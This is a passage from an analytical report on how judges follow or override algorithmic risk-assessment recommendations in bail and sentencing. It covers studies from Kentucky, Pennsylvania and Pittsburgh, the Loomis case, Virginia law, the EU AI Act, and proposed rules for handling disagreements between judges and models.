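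Some of that rise could still be due to the forecast, because the law also made discussing the risk level compulsory, when it had been optional. Albright therefore compared people just on either side of the cutoff. Someone with a pending case, a past misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug abuse and no verified local address scores 13 and gets the recommendation. If the officer also can't verify the person's means of support, the score is 14 and there is no recommendation.

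| Cutoff | What changes there | Extra lenient bail just below it, before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14) | The label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6) | The label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The jump at the upper cutoff grew by 6.2 percentage points, an increase of nearly 40 percent relative to the 16 percent of people with a score of 14 who got lenient bail. The lower cutoff helps show how much of that growth came from the label. The jump there was 80 percent as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already been hearing the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. Hearing it in the other 20 percent could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. On that estimate, the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

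That range accounts for uncertainty about the label but not for chance variation. Less than three months of data precede the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 was not statistically significant. If judges had been hearing the risk level in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would put the bottom of the range at about zero. Another of Albright's checks is more reassuring. Among people accused of misdemeanours who scored 0, the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent, even though judges could already see that these people were low risk and should have learned nothing from hearing the label.

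Albright cites similar evidence from a 2012 sentencing study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which looked at cases where someone had made an arithmetic mistake in applying the sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentence, although the error carried no information about the offender.

### A shield against blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge. A mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Judges who worry about their reputations will therefore lean towards harshness.

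In a simplified version of Albright's model, *p* is the chance of misconduct after lenient bail, *b* is the blame the judge suffers if it happens, *s* is the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail, and *j* is what it costs the judge to have jailed someone. The judge sets money bail when

*p* × *b* > *s* × *j*

Suppose *s* is 0.5, *j* is 1 and *b* is 4. The judge then sets money bail for anyone with a risk above 12.5 percent. If a lenient recommendation halves the blame to 2, the cutoff rises to 25 percent. A defendant with a 20 percent risk now avoids money bail, although the judge's risk estimate has not changed. The effect is the same as raising *c*, the weight the judge puts on a needlessly harsh decision.

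Albright told Minneapolis Fed writer Lisa Camner McKay that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature" (McKay (2025), in *Who decides*). Albright also cites a report that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A risk assessment can also increase the blame on a judge or prosecutor who is more lenient than it recommends. After someone released on low bail killed people, the district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the risk assessment.

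The data rule out the idea that recommendations affect judges only as forecasts, at least if judges mostly knew the risk levels already. They do not directly show that judges followed the recommendations to avoid blame. Judges may have felt bound to respect a statute, or may have found it easier to agree than to give even a short reason for disagreeing. Kentucky's recommendation also carried the legislature's authority. A recommendation from a county's own formula might protect judges less from blame and have less effect.

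If blame is the mechanism, judges could also use scores to defend harsh decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes this at pretrial hearings. Judges under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites the score only when it supports detention will appear to agree with the model, even though it did not influence the decision.

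Fear of blame may also explain why the mid-Atlantic bail judges became harsher for a few shifts after an unrelated violent crime. Albright suggests that the crime may have made leniency more dangerous to their reputations. If so, they were not misreading risk, but some defendants still lost their chance of release.

Albright measured bail decisions, not what happened afterwards. Judges can grant lenient bail more often without many more people going home, because some defendants who would have faced money bail would have paid it and been released anyway. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) summarises earlier work on Kentucky as finding no overall increase in releases.

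### How the same recommendation widened a racial gap

In the March 2024 version, Albright (2024) also compared Black and white defendants. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The main text of the 2025 version omits this analysis.

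Most of the racial difference came from variation among judges in how they responded to the law, not from individual judges treating their Black and white defendants differently. When Albright let the response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties, and fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black in more than half of those counties, while more than 30 percent are in a handful.

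Two hypothetical counties, one rural and one urban, show how this can happen. Each has 100 defendants with low scores, and before the law the judge in each gave lenient bail to 30 percent of these defendants of each race. The rural judge responds to the recommendation by raising that share to 50 percent, while the city judge ignores the recommendation and stays at 30 percent.

| After the law | White defendants given lenient bail | Black defendants given lenient bail |
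|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 |
| City | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 |
| Both | 63 of 150 (42%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Neither judge treats the races differently, but there is still an 8-point gap between the races. In the real data, a judge whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded about 4 points less to the recommendation.

Albright suggests that recommendations give judges less political cover in racially mixed places, but this is a guess. Rural and urban judges differ in many ways, and the link between a judge's response and the race of the defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for whether the county is rural.

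The racial gap in lenient bail would have been smaller if judges had overridden the recommendation less often. If they had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. In practice, they were 9.3 points less likely.

### Pennsylvania: a sentencing tool that judges ignored

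In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk assessment for sentencing, and courts began using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. It predicts whether a person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison, using a score from 0 to 18 based on age, gender, prior convictions, the type of offence and any juvenile record. Age adds 5 points for someone under 21 and none for someone over 49.

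Judges never see the total risk score. The sentencing form has a box that reads "Additional Information" if the person's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is typical. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a presentence report, in which a probation officer describes the person's background. The state hoped these reports would help judges find people suited to an alternative to prison.

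The tool therefore recommends neither prison nor probation, and its output does not fit into the agreement matrix. It can change a sentence only if the judge notices the box, orders a report they would not otherwise have ordered, and learns something important from it. The box also uses the same words for the safest and the most dangerous people, so the judge can't use it to tell them apart, which is what the score was designed to do.

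Pruss interviewed 23 judges and officials, including 15 criminal court judges in five counties. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. The state sentencing commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached took part, but Pruss thinks they probably knew more about the tool than most, and some who declined said they knew too little about it.

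Researchers often attribute such neglect to distrust of algorithms or fear of losing control, and Pruss found some of both. About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot." But most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing, and even keen supporters of other risk tools saw no value in this one. Pruss attributes the neglect more to how the state designed and introduced the tool.

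Judges already had settled habits about ordering presentence reports. Some ordered one after every trial and others almost never did, and nearly half said they learned little from the reports that they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. A report can take 60 days or more, so ordering one could keep a low-risk person facing a minor sentence in jail for extra weeks.

The commission had also removed the parts of the tool that judges might have found informative. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile and many concerned with racial bias. In response, it took out the risk score and a chart comparing the defendant with others. Several judges told Pruss they would have preferred to see the risk category or the calculation behind it.

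Many judges did not know about the tool. The pandemic had disrupted the training, and several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

Pruss, who discloses a history of activism against such technology, concludes that risk tools use up resources without demonstrated benefits and that this is a reason to abolish them. The interviews support that conclusion for this tool as Pennsylvania introduced it. They are weaker evidence against risk tools in general, because Kentucky's judges responded when the recommendation was plain and someone read it to them over the phone. Kentucky's law also set out what judges should do, so they could point to it if a release went wrong, whereas Pennsylvania's judges had only a box suggesting more paperwork, which offered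 no such protection.

The instrument is still in force. The 2026 text of the Pennsylvania Statutes, under *Adoption of risk assessment instrument*, requires the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to adopt one for courts to use. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, courts "shall use" it to identify cases that need more information. The commission's *Risk Assessment* page lists it with no mention of repeal or replacement, and its list of *Reports and Publications* includes a revalidation. A revalidation checks whether a score still predicts reoffending, but predictive accuracy was not the judges' main complaint. The law's continued existence is not evidence that judges read the box any more often than they did in Pruss's interviews.

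### Pittsburgh: judges who follow more and judges who follow less

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, studied bail judges in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024). The data come from Pittsburgh Municipal Court between 2017 and 2019, according to *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*, a digest by APPR, a group that promotes pretrial reform. Cases went to judges at random, so the researchers could attribute differences in outcomes to the judges.

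Judges varied widely in how often they followed the tool. When it recommended release, 15 percent of judges followed it less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. Those who departed from it often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and home area helped predict how often he or she followed the tool, but what the researchers knew about the judges left half of the variation unexplained.

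Judges who followed the tool often released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed it less often. Reoffending rates did not differ between the two groups of defendants, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the stricter judges followed it more often, more people could be released without affecting public safety.

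The comparison avoids the selective labels problem because it counts everyone assigned to a judge, whether released or detained. Comparing only released people would make strict judges look better, because they release only the safest people.

### Were the harsh overrides needless?

Suppose two judges each see 100 people whom the tool recommends for release. The strict judge releases 20, and the lenient one releases 20 similar people and 50 more. If both groups of 100 reoffend at the same rate, then the strict judge's decision to jail 50 more people made no net difference to reoffending. This could happen in several ways.

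| What detention does to the 50 people | Reoffend if released | Reoffend if detained at first | Harsh overrides that count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because all are harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 of 50 |
| Delays reoffending until they get out | 15 | 15 (the same people) | 15 of 50 |
| Stops some people and harms others | 15 | 15 (10 of the same people and 5 others) | 15 of 50 |

The usual standard is how a person would behave after a lenient decision. By that standard, the strict judge was right about 15 people in the second and third rows, but detention did not reduce the number of reoffenders in either row. RAND's result is therefore evidence that harsh overrides did not help reduce reoffending, but not that judges misjudged who was dangerous.

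It is hard to believe that the first row applies to so many people. The other two are possible only if the researchers followed people for long enough after detention ended. RAND's published summary gives neither the length of the follow-up nor a margin of error. If one in ten of those 50 people would have offended during the weeks when the strict judge held them, and detention had no later effect, the lenient judge's rate would be 5 points higher. The margin of error matters because a small study could miss a difference of that size. The summary also doesn't report missed court dates, a main concern at bail.

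The inference also depends on how cases reach judges. Suppose strict judges worked the shifts that brought in the most serious arrests, and 30 percent of their defendants would reoffend after lenient treatment, compared with 25 percent of the other judges' defendants. If both groups ended up at 25 percent, strictness would have prevented reoffending by 5 in every 100 of the strict judges' defendants, even though the two rates were equal. Random assignment removes this problem, as long as nobody can swap shifts or steer a case to a particular judge. Researchers can test for steering by checking whether different judges' defendants had similar scores, charges and records.

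Even when cases are assigned to judges perfectly at random, the judges' habits are not randomised. Judges who follow the tool more may also order more supervision or treatment, as the stronger judges in the mid-Atlantic city did, so a strict judge who copied only their release decisions could get worse results. The calculation for the two judges also assumes that the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would. If each releases some people the other would jail, equal totals could hide a benefit of detention for some defendants and a harm for others.

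It is also unclear how much the model contributed to these results. A judge who released 70 percent of defendants without looking at a score would still "follow" about 70 percent of the release recommendations. The Pittsburgh comparison is therefore largely between lenient and strict judges, whether or not the score influenced them. This matters little to a court considering whether it could safely release more low-scoring people, because the finding is about what happens to those people. To find out whether the score improves the choice of whom to release, researchers would have to hold the release rate fixed, as in the mid-Atlantic study.

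RAND's finding on race is compatible with Albright's, although they point in opposite directions. In Kentucky the racial gap grew because judges with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. In Pittsburgh all the judges drew from the same pool of defendants, and those who followed the recommendation more had less room to penalise criminal records and charges beyond what the score already did. The racial gap can therefore widen when some judges follow the recommendations less than others, even though it would narrow if all judges followed them.

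None of this carries over directly to sentencing, where a harsh override may be meant as deserved punishment.

### The average effect of adopting a tool

*Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2019) pooled 22 studies of what happened when courts and other agencies adopted risk tools. The studies covered about 1.4 million adults and adolescents at the pretrial and sentencing stages. Adoption was associated with less use of custody (an odds ratio of 0.63) and slightly less reoffending (0.85). At those ratios, if 50 percent of people had been locked up before adoption, about 39 percent would be afterwards, and a reoffending rate of 30 percent would fall to about 27 percent.

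Those effects would be valuable, but the evidence for them is poor. When Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies with a high risk of bias, neither result was statistically significant. They also found too little research to say how tools affect racial disparities.

A simple before-and-after study of Kentucky's 2011 law can be misleading, because the law also changed the mix of people who came before bail judges. One of its roughly 110 sections required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Albright left out those offences to avoid confusing the effect of the recommendation with the effect of the new arrest policy.

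Lawson and Vincent's newer review, *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* (2024), covers 21 published and unpublished articles on adult and juvenile tools from 2000 to mid-2023. According to APPR, it found "little evidence of differential treatment" of racial or ethnic groups as a result of using the tools, and called for more rigorous studies. This is evidence against the fear that risk tools usually make disparities worse. It doesn't rule out that they did so in Kentucky, where the harm came from how judges in different counties responded to them.

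An average over many places is also a poor guide to any one of them, because adopting a tool can mean very different things, from a clear instruction to release defendants in Kentucky to a box that judges did not read in Pennsylvania. A review that recorded how often judges followed each tool could show whether a tool failed or simply wasn't used.

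## Who decides when judge and model disagree: law and proposed rules

Virginia law requires a person to make every sentencing decision, and Wisconsin's highest court limits how much weight a judge may give a risk score. From December 2027, European Union rules will require that people using certain court tools be able to override them. These laws protect the judge's freedom to disagree with a model, but only Wisconsin's requires the judge to add anything to the model's assessment. Reformers have proposed further rules, such as requiring judges to give written reasons for jailing someone with a low score. Most of these proposals have little evidence behind them, and several could discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

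### What the law requires

A single short section of Virginia's criminal code, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools* (2025), requires the judge or other responsible official to make all decisions about bail, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. A formula therefore cannot replace the official, even if it would decide only the cases that judges handle worst. The section covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, which probably includes the state's own point score for drug, larceny and fraud offenders.

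The section does not require judges to explain an override in either direction, and it does not stop them from adopting every recommendation without reflection. Defendants may challenge the use of a recommendation only in ways that other laws already permit.

Wisconsin's rule comes from the state Supreme Court's decision in a sentencing appeal, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. He scored as high risk on all three scales of COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk score, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

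Loomis argued that the company kept the formula secret, that the score described groups rather than individuals, and that it took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider the score as one factor when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to incarcerate someone or for how long. Reports containing a score must include a warning about its limits, including the secrecy of the formula and the concern that it may overstate the risk of minority offenders.

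These restrictions are hard to reconcile. A judge who diverts someone from prison because of a low score has used the score to decide whether to incarcerate. The chief justice wrote separately to explain that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. That distinction is difficult to enforce when nobody can observe how much a score influenced a judge.

The court required judges to explain the factors, apart from the score, that independently support the sentence. This requirement matters most when the judge follows the score, because a judge who overrides it must already have some other reason. The court also expected judges to override some scores. It cited guidance from the state's corrections department that staff would disagree with a risk score in about 10 percent of cases, and said that judges should likewise use their discretion.

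The evidence a judge cites as independent support for a score may not be independent, though. Loomis's judge cited the defendant's poor record on supervision, but the COMPAS report also listed at least five returns to custody while on parole and four new arrests or charges while on probation. The same facts could count once in the score and again as a reason for agreeing with it. The judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin took this as a sign that the score had not been decisive. If judges could always truthfully say this, risk scores would neither harm nor improve sentencing, because a score can improve a judge's decisions only by sometimes changing them.

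The EU's AI Act instead regulates the tools themselves. *Annex III*, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes two that concern criminal courts. One is assessing a person's risk of reoffending on behalf of law enforcement authorities. The other is helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance puts reoffending scores used by criminal courts in the first group. Its page on the *Administration of justice and democratic processes* puts software that drafts judgments in the second, but leaves out software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases to judges. These examples may change, since the Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

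Simple point scores may fall outside the EU's AI Act, which defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A fixed list of points that a clerk adds up arguably doesn't infer anything. If so, a European court could adopt a tool like the Public Safety Assessment without meeting the Act's high-risk rules, although Virginia's much broader definition would probably cover such a tool.

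The people overseeing a tool covered by the EU AI Act must be able to understand its limits and to disregard or reverse its output (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer automatically. *Recital 61*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the final decision in court must remain "a human-driven activity". Article 14 does not require a judge to explain an override or to contribute anything the tool lacks.

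None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them until 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that tools already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them, so a court that already uses a high-risk tool may have until then.

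### Will judges simply defer to the model?

The right to override a risk score matters little if judges never exercise it. Critics fear that judges will defer to a score that looks scientific, and that a higher court's approval will reassure them that it is reliable.

Some experimental evidence supports the first worry. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law or law enforcement, including police officers, paralegals, lawyers and judges. Respondents said they distrusted algorithms but used their advice anyway. When they forecast reoffending, they gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to that of their peers or an experienced judge. When they chose a sentence, they gave the algorithm's advice as much weight as a judge's, though they relied most on prosecutors and experienced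 probation officers.

Using an algorithm's advice is not the same as relying on it too much, since it may be sensible to trust a decent forecast over a colleague's hunch. The cases were also hypothetical, and many respondents had jobs that do not involve sentencing.

Judges in real courts often override risk models, at sentencing in Virginia and at bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city. In Dane County, seeing the score made the bail judge only slightly more likely to agree with it. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) also conclude that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice, in the RAND report *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*.

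Frequent overrides are good evidence that judges don't simply defer to risk models. But judges could still be following the wrong recommendations and rejecting the right ones. The evidence also comes almost entirely from point systems, so it is a poor guide to how judges would treat a persuasive judgment drafted by software. A busy judge could sign the draft as it stands, but would have to write a new one to override it.

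### Rules for disagreements

The mildest proposal, which Ho made to Tulane University, suggests that judges pause and reconsider when they depart from the model. The pause would apply to both harsh and lenient overrides, but Ho's evidence concerns only harsh ones. The higher reoffending rate among low scorers whom judges jailed is only weak evidence of error, so the racial gap in who received probation is a better reason to pause. Ho offers no evidence that pausing would change any sentences. It could also make judges hesitate to show mercy to a 19-year-old with a high score, which limiting the pause to harsh overrides would avoid.

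Garrett and Monahan, the law professors who surveyed Virginia's judges, suggest requiring judges to give a convincing reason on the record whenever they disregard a low score, a rule that directly targets harsh overrides. Of the 85 judges who answered their survey, about six in ten thought having to write a reason would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed such a requirement. One judge objected that explanations taking 3 to 10 minutes each would slow the courts.

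The burden of writing explanations looks small. Virginia's judges rejected roughly 1,050 lenient recommendations in the year to June 2025. At 3 to 10 minutes each, the explanations would take about 50 to 175 hours statewide. Virginia had 161 circuit judges at the time of the survey, so each would spend between 20 minutes and just over an hour a year.

Written reasons may not explain much about a judge's decision. Kentucky's Supreme Court began requiring them for cash bail in 2013, and Garrett and Monahan report that some judges gave only a word or two. They also summarise an earlier study by Stevenson, which found that Kentucky's release rate rose after the reforms of 2011 and 2013 but fell back each time. By 2015 it was lower than before the first reform.

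Garrett and Monahan suggest that a drop-down menu could make giving reasons quicker. A judge might select that the offender's risk is higher than the score indicates, that the area has no suitable programme, or that the offender seems unlikely to respond to treatment. Judges could click through it carelessly, but honest answers would supply the reasons for disagreement, which the agreement matrix lacks. Researchers could test the forecasts of judges who chose the first reason, and legislators could see how often people went to jail because there was no treatment programme. The menu would also need an option for deserved punishment, or judges who jailed someone on that ground would have to misreport their reason.

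A stronger measure is to make the recommendation presumptive, so that it applies unless the judge finds a good reason to depart from it. Virginia's form currently recommends "alternative punishment" without naming one. Garrett and Monahan think a specific recommendation of no jail or prison for the lowest-risk offenders might have more influence. The best evidence that stronger recommendations influence judges is the rise in lenient bail after Kentucky's 2011 law. New Jersey gave its bail judges a detailed framework for using the Public Safety Assessment, and the number of people in jail before trial fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. But New Jersey was also replacing its money bail system, so the framework may not have caused the drop.

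How well a presumption works depends on the quality of the recommendation. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail more often than the judge ordered it, so a presumption in favor of following the formula either way would probably have led to more needless cash bail. At sentencing, a presumption of prison for high scorers would work against the leniency that Virginia's judges show to young people. A presumption of leniency for low scorers avoids both problems, though it would put pressure on judges to be lenient even when they had real private information about a danger.

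Clearer presentation would affect all four cells, because it changes what the judge knows before deciding. Virginia's form labels people as low risk without giving a probability. When the state checked its drug instrument in 2012, 12 percent of the lower-risk group had a new felony conviction within three years of release, compared with 44 percent of the higher-risk group. A judge who imagined that half of low scorers would reoffend might jail fewer of them after seeing the 12 percent figure. After seeing the 44 percent figure, judges might treat high scorers more harshly, or might notice that most of them were not convicted again. According to Garrett and Monahan, the wording of a forecast can strongly affect how people use it, but research has not settled whether graphs improve decisions in criminal courts.

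Courts could also tell judges how their decisions turned out. Listing only the released defendants who reoffended would be harmful, because judges would see where they had been too lenient but never where they had been too harsh. It would be fairer to compare outcomes for everyone assigned to one judge with outcomes for everyone assigned to that judge's colleagues, counting time in jail as well as new crimes. Garrett and Monahan also warn against penalising judges whose counties have few alternatives to prison. Virginia could make a modest start by changing the concurrence rate that legislators see, so that jailing someone with a low risk score no longer counts as agreement.

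It would be much harder to limit the discretion of judges whose overrides do badly. The mid-Atlantic study supports the idea in principle, because differences between its bail judges persisted over time. But those judges averaged only about 610 cases each and released about 500 of the defendants. With numbers that small, chance alone could move a judge's misconduct rate by about 3 percentage points either way, more than the 2.4 points by which the average judge fell short of the score. A court that acted on a single period of such data would restrict some competent judges and miss some poor ones, and at sentencing it would also restrict judges for being merciful.

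A higher court can sometimes act against a pattern of overrides without ranking individual judges. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that bail judges had departed from release recommendations up to 66 percent of the time, and ruled that the county's bail system violated the right to due process. The appeals court largely upheld the ruling but thought requiring written reasons for every refusal would be too burdensome.

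Of these proposals, only clearer presentation and feedback address cases where the judge and the model agree, even though a judge who follows a mistaken recommendation to jail someone does as much damage as one who wrongly overrides a lenient recommendation. Warren and colleagues recommend that courts disclose in their findings when AI has informed a decision, and that defence lawyers have full access to the tool and its reasoning. This would help people whom both the model and the judge treated harshly, who have the most to gain from challenging a score. But a judge could still say, as Loomis's judge did, that the score had made no difference.

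### Must a person decide?

The argument for giving the formula more power rests on accuracy and consistency. The Model Penal Code's commentary calls the superiority of statistical prediction "one of the best-established facts in the decision-making literature", and the mid-Atlantic results fit that view for most bail judges. A formula also gives the same answer to two people with the same record, whereas Garrett and Monahan found that individual judges in Virginia gave alternative sentences to anywhere from 7 to 85 percent of low scorers. Different caseloads and local programmes explain some of that range, but probably not all of it.

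Loomis objected that a person deserves an individual sentence, not one based on how similar people behaved. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin partly agreed, saying that a score which determined the sentence would raise due process problems. But judges also generalise from other people, because their sense of who is dangerous comes from the defendants they remember. The objection is strongest when the judge has learned something unusual about the person in court, and much weaker when the judge is relying on the same age and criminal record that the formula uses.

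Others argue that someone must answer for a decision to lock a person up. A judge can hear the defendant and explain the sentence, and an appeal court can review it. This is a good argument against secret formulas such as COMPAS. It is weaker against formulas that anyone can check, because a published point system is easier to examine than a judge's intuition, and successful appeals against bail decisions and sentences are rare.

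The strongest argument for leaving sentencing to judges is that a risk score does not measure what an offender deserves. For this reason, the Wisconsin court called risk tools "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence. Defenders of binding rules can reply that legislatures already decide in advance what some offenders deserve when they set mandatory terms. A legislature could likewise decide that nobody with a low score should go to prison for a minor theft. That would still be a human judgment about punishment, but it would apply to a whole class of people and could not take into account an offender's remorse or unusual harm to a victim.

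Limiting retributivism may set a minimum sentence as well as a maximum. A binding lenient recommendation might fall below the minimum but could never exceed the maximum, whereas a binding harsh one could force a judge to punish someone more than the crime deserves because of crimes the person may never commit. So the case for removing the judge's discretion is much stronger when the model recommends leniency.

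People who want judges to decide because judges know more than the model should change their minds if most judges' overrides turn out to do harm. Those who believe a defendant is owed a decision by another person can keep their view despite that evidence, but they should be willing to say how many extra crimes or needless jail terms they would accept to uphold it.
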